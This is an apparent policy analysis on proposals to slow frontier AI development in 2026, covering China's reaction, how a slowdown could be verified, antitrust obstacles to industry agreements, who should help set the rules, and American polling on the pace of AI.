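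Under Amodei's waiting period, China could still learn from the same models, because the wait restricts internal research but not the release of models. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set the leader back by about 50 to 70 days a year. At that rate, a six-month lead over a rival that doesn't slow down would last about two and a half to three and a half years.

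Better measurements may not settle how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that some people treat China's resources and ambitions as achievements, so they feel threatened even when benchmarks show a steady American lead. For them, "get ahead first" is a permanent reason not to slow down.

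### China's reply

China's government responded angrily to the September calls. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Beijing called them "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, warned that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from governing the technology.

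Beijing had reason to read Amodei's essay this way, because he wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and combined the slowdown with tighter chip controls. The reply therefore shows that China rejects a slowdown designed to preserve American superiority, but not whether it would accept equal limits. The two governments have since agreed to talk about AI. There is also evidence that Chinese companies intend to race. Roussel and colleagues report that shortly after the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach superintelligence.

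Amodei ranks possible agreements from easiest to hardest, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The easiest would forbid a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next come tests before release, then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and finally a general slowdown or pause. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. Satellites could count missile launchers, but The New Indian Express objects that nobody can tell from outside whether the AI in a data centre is training its own successor or answering questions about recipes.

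### How could anyone check?

Governments can track advanced chips by recording who buys them and checking roughly where they are. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install. Tracking doesn't reveal what a chip is computing, and it misses chips made in China and chips already smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

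Large data centres are easier to find. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days if each ran at 40 per cent of its peak speed. The chips, cooling and other equipment would draw about 45 megawatts. Satellites can already spot buildings, power lines and cooling equipment on this scale, and inspectors inside could count the chips. A developer could still divide a run among several smaller sites, and much of the research that improves models uses far fewer chips. No treaty gives American or Chinese inspectors access to the other country's data centres.

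Inspectors could check a training run if developers kept logs and saved copies of the model's weights at intervals. They would rerun a few randomly chosen segments of the run to see whether the declared data and number of operations produced the next saved copy. This could expose a false account of a declared run, but not a secret run on undeclared chips. Repeating a run exactly is also technically difficult, and developers won't want to show a rival government their data and methods.

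In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues examined how to combine such methods. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually use these layers to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but some of the technology has yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat. In 2026, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress still recommended that the US government speed up work on verification technology, among other preparations.

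Employees can report things that machines don't record, such as an order to use a new model for research during a waiting period. This method is closest to ready in the United States, where California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks and METR has already interviewed Anthropic's staff. It would work less well in China, where an employee who informed foreign inspectors could go to prison. Even in the United States, reporting works only if employees feel safe and evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That would give Accenture a strong financial reason to avoid offending Anthropic.

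Several weak checks can add up to a useful one. If four independent methods each had a 20 per cent chance of catching a cheat, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8^4, or 59 per cent, which is above the 47 per cent needed when *C* is 1. But a government that can hide a data centre can probably also hide its chips and choose loyal staff, so the true figure would be lower. A limit on very large training runs is the most realistic international rule for now. Limits on recursive self-improvement are much harder to verify, because compliance depends on how developers use models, not only on how much compute they have.

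### Why companies can't simply agree to wait

American companies would face a legal problem even if they trusted one another completely. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, so they don't examine the effects or accept a good motive as an excuse. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that this category includes price fixing and agreements whose sole purpose is to restrict output. A pact to delay better models could fall into this category.

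A court might instead apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Even then, safety is hard to count as a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Companies that agree to slow down because competition makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

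The penalties include fines of up to $100 million for companies, or more if the gains or losses were larger, and up to ten years in prison for executives. Injured customers can sue for three times their losses. By 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Such a claim requires proof of an agreement, and public praise for the same essay is weak proof if each company then sets its own timetable.

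Companies still have several lawful options. Each can slow down alone, and Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Rivals can also lobby together for a law. Holland & Knight says a court would see an agreement to slow down collectively very differently from an agreement to fund safety research together while each company decides its own timetable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an industry standards body before the essay appeared, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*, which draws on the *Washington Post*. Common tests carry less legal risk than a rule that everyone must stop at a certain capability.

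Amodei asked for a limited antitrust exemption, which *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes as a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Existing law offers only partial help. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats joint research ventures more leniently, and those that notify the government face only single damages, but the Act was not written for agreements to slow down. The Justice Department can also issue a business review letter telling companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but the letter does not stop customers from suing. The Defense Production Act offers a stronger legal defence for some voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises, though officials would have to show that a slowdown served national defence.

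Congress could create a clearer antitrust exemption, but Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, opposes one. He says a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology under an antitrust waiver. Congress could meet part of his objection by limiting the exemption to safety thresholds, excluding prices and customers, and requiring officials to attend meetings and publish the results. A law ordering every frontier company to wait would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would not need to agree on anything. Amodei considers regulation covering all American frontier companies the most effective method.

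Trump claimed criminal and regulatory power over AI companies on 14 September, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*, which made official help look less likely. Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* gives a fuller text of the post, in which he singles out Amodei, saying his administration has already stopped him from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and tells "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. He did not threaten to prosecute companies for slowing down together, and a post cannot change antitrust law.

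But Trump's administration runs the Justice Department, which would issue a business review letter or bring a criminal case. This gave companies more reason to avoid joint commitments and to record each delay as their own decision. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay in November were unilateral, so the threat did not prevent companies from slowing down alone. It may have discouraged them from coordinating, but coordination already carried legal risk before Trump wrote anything.

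### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Anthropic's pause on general releases is a first test of how much Chinese developers rely on American models to make progress. If Chinese models improve more slowly over the next six to nine months, especially at coding, American companies have more room to slow down than their lead suggests. If Chinese progress continues at the same rate, Trump's objection is stronger. Researchers would need to allow for changes in China's chip supply and for new models from Google and others, which Chinese developers could use instead of Anthropic's.

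Verification needs to be tested in an exercise where one team tries to hide a training run, or the use of a new model for research, and another tries to find it with the methods a treaty would allow. The result would replace guesses about detection with a measured rate. American companies could run such an exercise now, and a joint one with China would also show whether Beijing was willing to admit inspectors.

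Settling the competition-law question will take a ruling on an actual agreement, or a business review letter that sets out what rivals may discuss. It is harder to learn how much each government fears losing control of AI, since a government may exaggerate its fear to get an agreement or hide it to look strong. A government's actions are better evidence than its speeches when they require it to give something up. For example, Beijing could delay a leading Chinese model for safety reasons, or Washington could accept inspections of its own data centres. Either step would give the other government more reason to believe that its rival wanted a slowdown to hold.

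## Who should take part: the competing answers

Even if rivals would keep to a slowdown, somebody has to write its terms. Companies, legislators, scientists, unions, campaigners and countries without an AI industry all want to take part. Taking part can mean giving evidence, drafting the terms, voting on them or blocking them, and a group can have a good claim to one of these roles but a poor claim to the others.

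### Four roles at the table

Giving evidence means supplying facts and opinions that others are free to ignore. Drafting means choosing the words of a rule, including its definitions and thresholds. Voting means helping to decide whether to adopt it. Blocking means stopping it alone, as a president can with a veto. Some blocking is informal. For example, a company with the only data on an unreleased model can stall a rule by withholding the data.

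Drafting a rule can matter more than voting on it. In 1978 the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed what happens when voters can only accept or reject a proposal. Suppose current law lets a new AI model help build its successor immediately, but most legislators want a 60-day wait. If they prefer whichever option is closer to 60 days, they will accept any wait shorter than 120. They would therefore pass a 119-day wait if a cautious drafter proposed it, or a ten-day wait if an AI company did. If legislators can amend the text, the result moves back towards 60. But if somebody who wants 20 days can block the law, no wait of 40 days or more will pass, whoever drafts it.

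A veto also favours the status quo. No federal law slows frontier AI today, so a veto over new rules mostly protects fast development. If Congress imposed a pause, a veto over lifting it would protect the pause. Giving every group a veto would make any change difficult. If eight groups each had an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, a proposal would pass only 43 per cent of the time.

### Should everyone affected have a say?

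*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that "decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room." Political theorists call a broader version of this idea the all-affected principle. Medieval lawyers took it from a Roman maxim that what touches all must have the approval of all. Robert Dahl gave it a modern form in *After the Revolution?* (1970), writing that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. People usually defend their own interests better than others do, and a government that never has to answer to them can ignore those interests with little consequence. For example, a nurse in Nairobi has no vote in American elections, but she could die in a catastrophe that an American company caused.

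The usual objection to giving everyone affected by a decision a say in it is that this includes nearly everyone. Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that the principle is also circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who is in the group. He argued that avoiding this circularity requires including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in practice means giving almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Robert Nozick had already questioned whether being affected by a decision gives someone a right to a say in it. In his example, four men propose to the same woman, and her answer deeply affects all of them without giving any of them a right to vote on it.

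Some theorists therefore give a vote only to people who must obey the decision. For a waiting period, that would be a few AI companies and their staff, which seems far too narrow when the danger falls on others. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that power should be proportional to what a person has at stake. Their proposal works better with four roles than with one. Someone slightly affected could have a right to submit evidence and receive a reasoned answer, while people with more at stake could also vote. But if human survival is at stake, everyone alive has about the same stake, so proportionality does not shrink the group much.

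Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* gives a different reason to include the public, which is that companies build AI from the public's information. That is a good argument for sharing the profits, but it is less clear why supplying training data should entitle someone to decide how fast development goes.

### Frontier companies and their evaluators

Companies claim a role in the negotiations because their staff know how the newest models behave and which safeguards are workable. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, argued in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023) that governments had to include technology companies in governing AI. In an article for the International Monetary Fund, Bremmer and Suleyman also conceded that the people who will control AI have little incentive to regulate themselves.

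Some critics say that anyone in the industry who asks for rules has selfish motives. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that he signed the employees' July letter because he agreed with it, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He may well be right, but sincere people can still write definitions that suit their employer. Their knowledge is therefore a better reason to consult them than to let them draft the rules alone.

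OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to do more than give evidence. In October 2026 they were setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, an industry-funded body to coordinate incident reporting and testing before release. Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokers fund and which writes many of their rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, must generally approve those rules. Austin objects that the AI version has no such agency above it. Congress could create one, though she doubts that it will.

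Independent scientists and evaluators can check the companies' evidence. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that she also co-wrote a paper warning of regulatory capture. The paper notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

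To avoid conflicts of interest like Accenture's, companies could pay into a public fund, and an agency could choose the evaluator. Congress could then let evaluators hold back a model after a serious finding until the agency rules.

### Elected legislators

Legislators are the only claimants who can both bind companies that would never volunteer and be removed by voters. Yet even a large majority may not be enough to pass a law. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* puts the Democrats at 56 or more seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. It normally takes 60 senators to end debate on a bill, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a presidential veto. With 56 and 250 seats, united Democrats would need four Republican senators to pass a law, or 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump.

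Legislatures are also slow, and few members have technical training. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests that ordinary top-down regulation may fit AI poorly because the technology is complex and changes fast. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) adds that companies can take advantage of differences between countries' laws. Legislators can address AI's complexity and speed of change by letting an expert agency draft the technical details while they keep the vote. That doesn't remove the differences between countries' laws, and it requires people to trust the agency. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, sees a "crisis" of legitimacy because Americans want action on AI but have little confidence in either the federal government or technology executives.

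### Small and open-weight developers

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai makes the case for smaller developers, responding to a 2023 proposal for licensing and other controls on frontier models. He predicts that such rules would make the frontier "inaccessible to everyone who doesn't work at a small number of companies", and that the companies controlling the most powerful models could then shape what people believe. In July 2026, according to *Civic Wave* (2026), many AI companies and organisations signed a statement that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety. Its supporters included leaders of large companies, such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

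Small developers should see drafts early because they know what a rule costs a company with ten employees and are likely to notice a definition that accidentally bans publishing model weights. But the public would bear the risk from a dangerous model that nobody can recall once it is released, which weakens any claim these developers have to a veto. A legislator could require the drafters to publish the estimated cost for small companies and to consider a cheaper version, without requiring them to adopt it.

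### Workers and civil-society groups

*Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026), from the Washington think tank New America, argues that people gain standing only when worker and community groups are organised and have the resources to take part where key decisions are made. New America is right to stress resources. A formal right to comment does little for a union that has nobody to read a 300-page draft, when a company can send a team of lawyers.

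American workers have few legal rights over the pace of AI development. A unionised employer must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but in 1981 the Supreme Court held that a company did not have to bargain over a decision to close part of its business, only over the effects on staff. A company would probably argue that this rule also covers a decision to train a new model.

Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, would give workers power inside the company. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* reports that she wants to go beyond protecting whistleblowers. In *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), she proposed a company parliament with one chamber for investors and one for workers, in which decisions need a majority in both. German law gives workers less power, because although they elect half of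 the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 employees, the shareholders' side normally chooses the chair, who can break a tie.

The plan's weakness is that the people most exposed to AI work outside the companies that build it. Anthropic's engineers may own shares that gain value when development speeds up, while translators and call-centre staff risk losing their jobs. Unions could speak for some of those people, but only about a tenth of American workers belong to one. Still, the employees' letter shows that insiders sometimes ask for restraint against their own financial interest, and they can report dangers that outsiders would not see.

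Civil-society groups claim to speak for people whom nobody else has invited to take part. In Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), the European citizens' movement Eumans objects to AI development "on terms set almost entirely by a handful of companies and two governments". One Project's *How to Make AI* goes further and proposes that the public set AI's rules, goals and profits, and have power over its ownership. Legislators can fairly ask who elected these groups and who pays them. The groups can answer that they don't need a mandate to give evidence or bring court challenges, because the merit of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it, but that answer would not justify giving them votes.

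### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, who listen to experts and interest groups for a period and then make recommendations. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* calls such assemblies "proven methods for expressing an informed, coherent will on complex issues". According to *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, the assemblies are legitimate because their members are far more representative than those of a typical elected body.

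In Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas proposes a narrow role for citizens. A council of 100 Americans would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three "constitutions", meaning sets of principles for how AI models should behave, from candidates written by AI companies and others, but would not draft any themselves. The federal government would enforce the choice through its contracts. By the logic of Romer and Rosenthal, much would depend on who could submit candidates, because citizens would have little choice if every candidate suited the companies.

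The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of a book by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, attacks the idea of replacing elections with lotteries. Landemore wants citizens to govern without professional politicians. The reviewer thinks this would rescue the democratic idea "by wringing the democracy out of it". Citizens could not vote out rulers chosen by lottery. The objection is much weaker against an assembly that only advises a legislature.

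In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on lotteries and reasoned debate, and should study enduring publics and how these shape what people do together. An assembly disbands after its report, which is a reason to also involve unions and campaigns that can still be active five years later when a minister tries to drop the policy.

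### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Noema, 23 September 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, apply the idea to the slowdown. They see a race between companies within a race between countries. American companies resist binding rules by pointing to China, so ending the race between countries would take away the companies' best excuse.

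Landemore and Tang compare the races between companies and between countries to a stag hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well for days, but each could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. If one leaves, the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so hunters who trust one another will stay. Landemore and Tang conclude that companies and countries need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators could supply the verification, but when a company hires them and sets the risk thresholds, they cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The witness would be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

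The comparison to a stag hunt holds only if everyone fears catastrophe enough, as in the game between two equal developers. A government that thinks the danger is small will still prefer to keep developing AI, even if a credible witness confirms that the others have slowed down.

Assemblies usually choose members by lot and then adjust the selection to match the population. Tang has described how Taiwan did this in 2024 for an assembly on fraudulent online advertisements. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and, from those who responded, chose 447 people who statistically matched the population. They deliberated at tables of ten, and a member had to persuade the other nine before an idea went further.

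A world lottery that gave everyone the same chance would put about 180 Indians, 170 Chinese and 40 Americans in an assembly of 1,000. Neither superpower could outvote the rest, which helps make the assembly independent. But the American government might refuse to listen to a body in which Americans held 4 per cent of the seats, and the Chinese government could put pressure on members who have to go home to China. Tang also concedes that even with 10,000 members, most of humanity would not be invited, and wants other ways for people to take part.

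The September essay is about the pace of frontier development. A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposed a three-stage process for answering broader questions: what people want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI companies would first use their own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft "constitution" within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI moderators. Finally, local and national assemblies, and referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly, which could ratify, change or replace the draft. The United Nations would be the natural body to convene the global assembly.

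The first stage is fast because it relies on the companies, and this is also its main fault. The companies' models would combine millions of answers into one text, and so would write the first draft of rules that the companies must follow. Landemore acknowledges that models often express more extreme values than ordinary people do and flatten moral differences. She suggests using several models, which would leave a record of the differences between their outputs, and letting the slower human stages correct them. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes another danger, that online participation can produce plenty of engagement but no real influence unless an institution has committed to using the results.

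Landemore's model for the legal force of the August constitution is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. States that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips. The United Nations adopted the declaration in 1948, but the two treaties that turned most of it into binding law did not take effect until 1976, and a slowdown that took 28 years to bind anyone would be useless. An assembly could have an effect sooner if governments promised in advance to vote on its recommendations and explain any they rejected.

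### Countries without frontier companies

The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). That leaves about 5 per cent for everyone else. Many countries that could not build a rival frontier model still want a say in the standards that will shape their societies.

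Middle powers could use access to their customers as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa to join EU members in requiring independent audits and testing before a model can be released in their markets. Together, those economies are roughly as large as the American one. A group of that size could block sales, which may give it more influence than a vote in a UN body whose decisions the US government ignores. It could even affect how companies develop models, by refusing any model whose developer had skipped a waiting period.

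The group would have trouble staying together. A company could offer its newest model, or a large data centre, to the first member that dropped the conditions. If an American company cared more about winning the race than about foreign sales, it could keep its best model for internal research and sell nothing new abroad.

### Representative, transparent and accountable

Mackenzie Austin argues that any arrangement must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. She complains that a handful of American executives and officials make high-stakes decisions in private meetings, and that nobody elected Sam Altman to choose how much harm the world should accept in return for AI's benefits.

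Few of the proposals pass on all three counts. The companies' standards body could publish everything it does and still represent only its members. Congress is accountable at elections, but it over-represents small states in the Senate and doesn't represent foreigners. Landemore's global assembly would be the most representative, but voters couldn't remove its members. Austin's test is therefore more useful for judging a whole system than a single body. In such a system, a representative assembly can recommend rules, an accountable legislature can vote on them, and both can publish their reasons.

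### What speed, secrecy and expertise cost

Some decisions can't wait for a citizens' assembly. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks assemblies are well suited to judging what society values and how much risk it will bear, partly because this doesn't usually require members to diagnose an urgent technical incident. France's climate convention, one of Xiyue's examples, met over about nine months. If a company released a new generation of models every four months, it would release two more before such an assembly reported. Officials would have to respond to a dangerous model long before then, within limits that a slower, more representative process had already set.

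Secrecy is harder to reconcile with public participation, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show. American courts have the same difficulty in spying cases, where a 1980 law lets prosecutors ask a judge for permission to replace a secret document with a summary, as long as the defendant can make substantially the same defence with it. An AI agency could similarly have an evaluator with full access certify that the public summary supports the same conclusion as the secret file.

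Experts are better at estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, but they have no special authority over how much of that risk other people should accept. Separating these two questions reduces the conflict between expertise and legitimacy.

### Who would do what in setting a waiting period?

For Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps to build the next, Congress could divide the roles like this:

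| Participant | Evidence | Drafting | Voting | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | Must disclose test results and internal use | Comment publicly on drafts | No | No, but may appeal to a court |
| Congress | Holds hearings | Sets the purpose and the limits | Yes | Yes |
| Expert agency | Collects it | Writes the technical details | No | May extend a wait, up to a maximum |
| Scientists and evaluators | Test models and check disclosures | Advise the agency | No | May hold a model briefly after a serious finding |
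| Small and open-weight developers | Report likely costs | Comment on which models the rule covers | No | No |
| Workers and unions | Report breaches in confidence | Comment, with funding for advice | No | No |
| Civil-society groups | Report harms that others miss | Comment | No | May ask a court to enforce the law |
| Citizens chosen by lot | Question all sides | Recommend how much delay to accept | Only on their advice to Congress | No |
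| Other countries | Share incident reports | Negotiate matching rules | In their own legislatures | May refuse access to their markets |

The president would keep the constitutional power to veto the law.

Suppose evaluators would find a dangerous fault 70 per cent of the time in 60 days and 80 per cent of the time in 90. These figures are invented, and evaluators would have to produce real ones. The longer wait adds ten percentage points to the chance of finding the fault, but it delays progress by ten more days per generation if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. Companies and evaluators can argue about the numbers, but citizens and legislators should decide whether the better chance of finding a fault is worth the delay.

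Whether the rule worked would depend on how the agency drafted it. The agency would have to define when training ends, how much better a model must be to count as significantly more capable, and which research qualifies for the safety exemption. A company that wrote those definitions could ensure that a 90-day wait barely affected it. If the company had to submit public comments instead, anyone could compare its requests with the final definitions.

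Congress would also have to say what happens if the agency reaches the last day without a decision. If the company may then use the model, an administration that wants speed can get it by understaffing the agency. If the company must keep waiting, the agency can block the model indefinitely without giving a reason. One compromise is to extend the deadline once, automatically, by 30 days. The agency would then have to publish a decision, which the company, or a group that thinks the model is dangerous, could challenge in court.

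## What the public and AI researchers say about pace and control

If citizens should help decide how much delay to accept, polls are the closest available guide to what they would choose. In 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast and that safety should come before speed. Fewer supported a halt than supported general caution, and few trusted companies or political parties with the rules. AI researchers were much more divided in the last large survey of their views, in 2023.

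### Most Americans think AI is moving too fast

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. It asked whether AI in the United States was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent answered "too quickly" and 8 per cent "too slowly". Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans answered "too quickly". The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

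Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults on almost the same dates, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, given four views of what American AI companies should do, 30 per cent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Respondents favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" by 86 per cent to 9 per cent.

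In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 per cent wanted to slow or stop AI development, while 64 per cent in the AP-NORC poll thought it was moving too fast. Chance is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap, because the margin of error for the difference is about √(2.9² + 3.5²), or 4.5 points. The news had not changed between the polls either. The more likely reason is that Quinnipiac linked a slower pace to safety, while AP-NORC asked only about pace.

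Other 2026 polls on pace also vary. YouGov (2026) found in early May that 71 per cent of respondents said "too fast". *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) covers a September poll in which half of voters said the same. A *Wall Street Journal* poll found that 57 per cent supported immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent supported a pause in AI development and data-centre construction. People may oppose AI development and data centres for different reasons, so the 63 per cent figure doesn't show how many would support pausing research if no data centre were planned for their town.

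### Safety, cost and China in the question

Pollsters get very different majorities depending on which alternative to caution they offer. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between managing risks carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. A May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, with a margin of error of 3 points, set protecting the public against promoting innovation (*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). CNBC polled 1,000 registered voters from 14 to 18 October about a pause, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*.

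| Choice offered | Poll | More cautious answer | Faster answer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 8% |
| Require independent safety standards, even if development slows? | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 86% | 9% |
| Protect the public interest, or promote innovation? | Fox News, May 2026 | 80% | 19% |
| Develop carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | Fox News, December 2025 | about 80% | about 20% |
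| Pause until Congress adopts safety rules, or continue so as not to fall behind China? | CNBC, October 2026 | 52% | 32% |

Mentioning China made almost no difference between the results of the two Fox News questions. The CNBC result is much closer, and the main change in its question is the wording of the cautious option. "Careful" development sounds as if it requires no sacrifice, whereas a pause stops development and depends on Congress acting. Given the margin of error, support for CNBC's pause could be slightly below half. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 55 per cent wanted development to continue while Congress wrote the rules, and 27 per cent wanted a pause.

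Americans also care about the race with China when pollsters ask about it separately. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 per cent agreed that staying ahead was important. In the AP-NORC poll, just under half called competing with China extremely or very important, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Most people seem to want both, but would choose safety if they could have only one. These results weaken Trump's claim to speak for public opinion on AI, but they aren't evidence against his argument about what China would do.

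It is harder to judge whether the public would accept the drawbacks of regulation. Quinnipiac found that 91 per cent considered guardrails important and 86 per cent supported safety standards that might slow development. But few respondents would notice slower development. A later cancer treatment or a smaller pension would be a harder test. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) came closer to such a test by having 1,202 adults consider the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Respondents were receptive to the argument, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five regulatory proposals before Congress that they were shown.

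Campaigners often get higher numbers by asking people to agree with a statement, because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, especially when they hear no opposing one. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. It found that 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82 per cent agreed that a company should have to prove it can control smarter-than-human AI before building it. The 30-point gap between that last result and support for CNBC's pause partly reflects the difference between the policies, but probably also the question format.

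### How much do people care?

Concern about AI is widespread but often mild. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that when an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked in October how large various risks were, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. The two results are compatible, since someone can worry about a danger without thinking it likely.

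In the same October poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. Public support for safety rules is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of support for Amodei's waiting period, which is aimed mainly at loss of control. *Proceed with Caution*, from the centrist Washington think tank Third Way, found that voters worry most about their families, finances and personal information, and less about the pace of AI development.

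Pollsters also tend to overstate how much AI affects votes. Nearly three quarters of voters told Quinnipiac that they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails, but the pollster had raised the subject (WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026)). Data centres are the most visible part of the AI industry, yet most of the 1,503 likely voters in an early September *New York Times*/Siena poll had other priorities, mainly the economy and foreign policy (TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026)).

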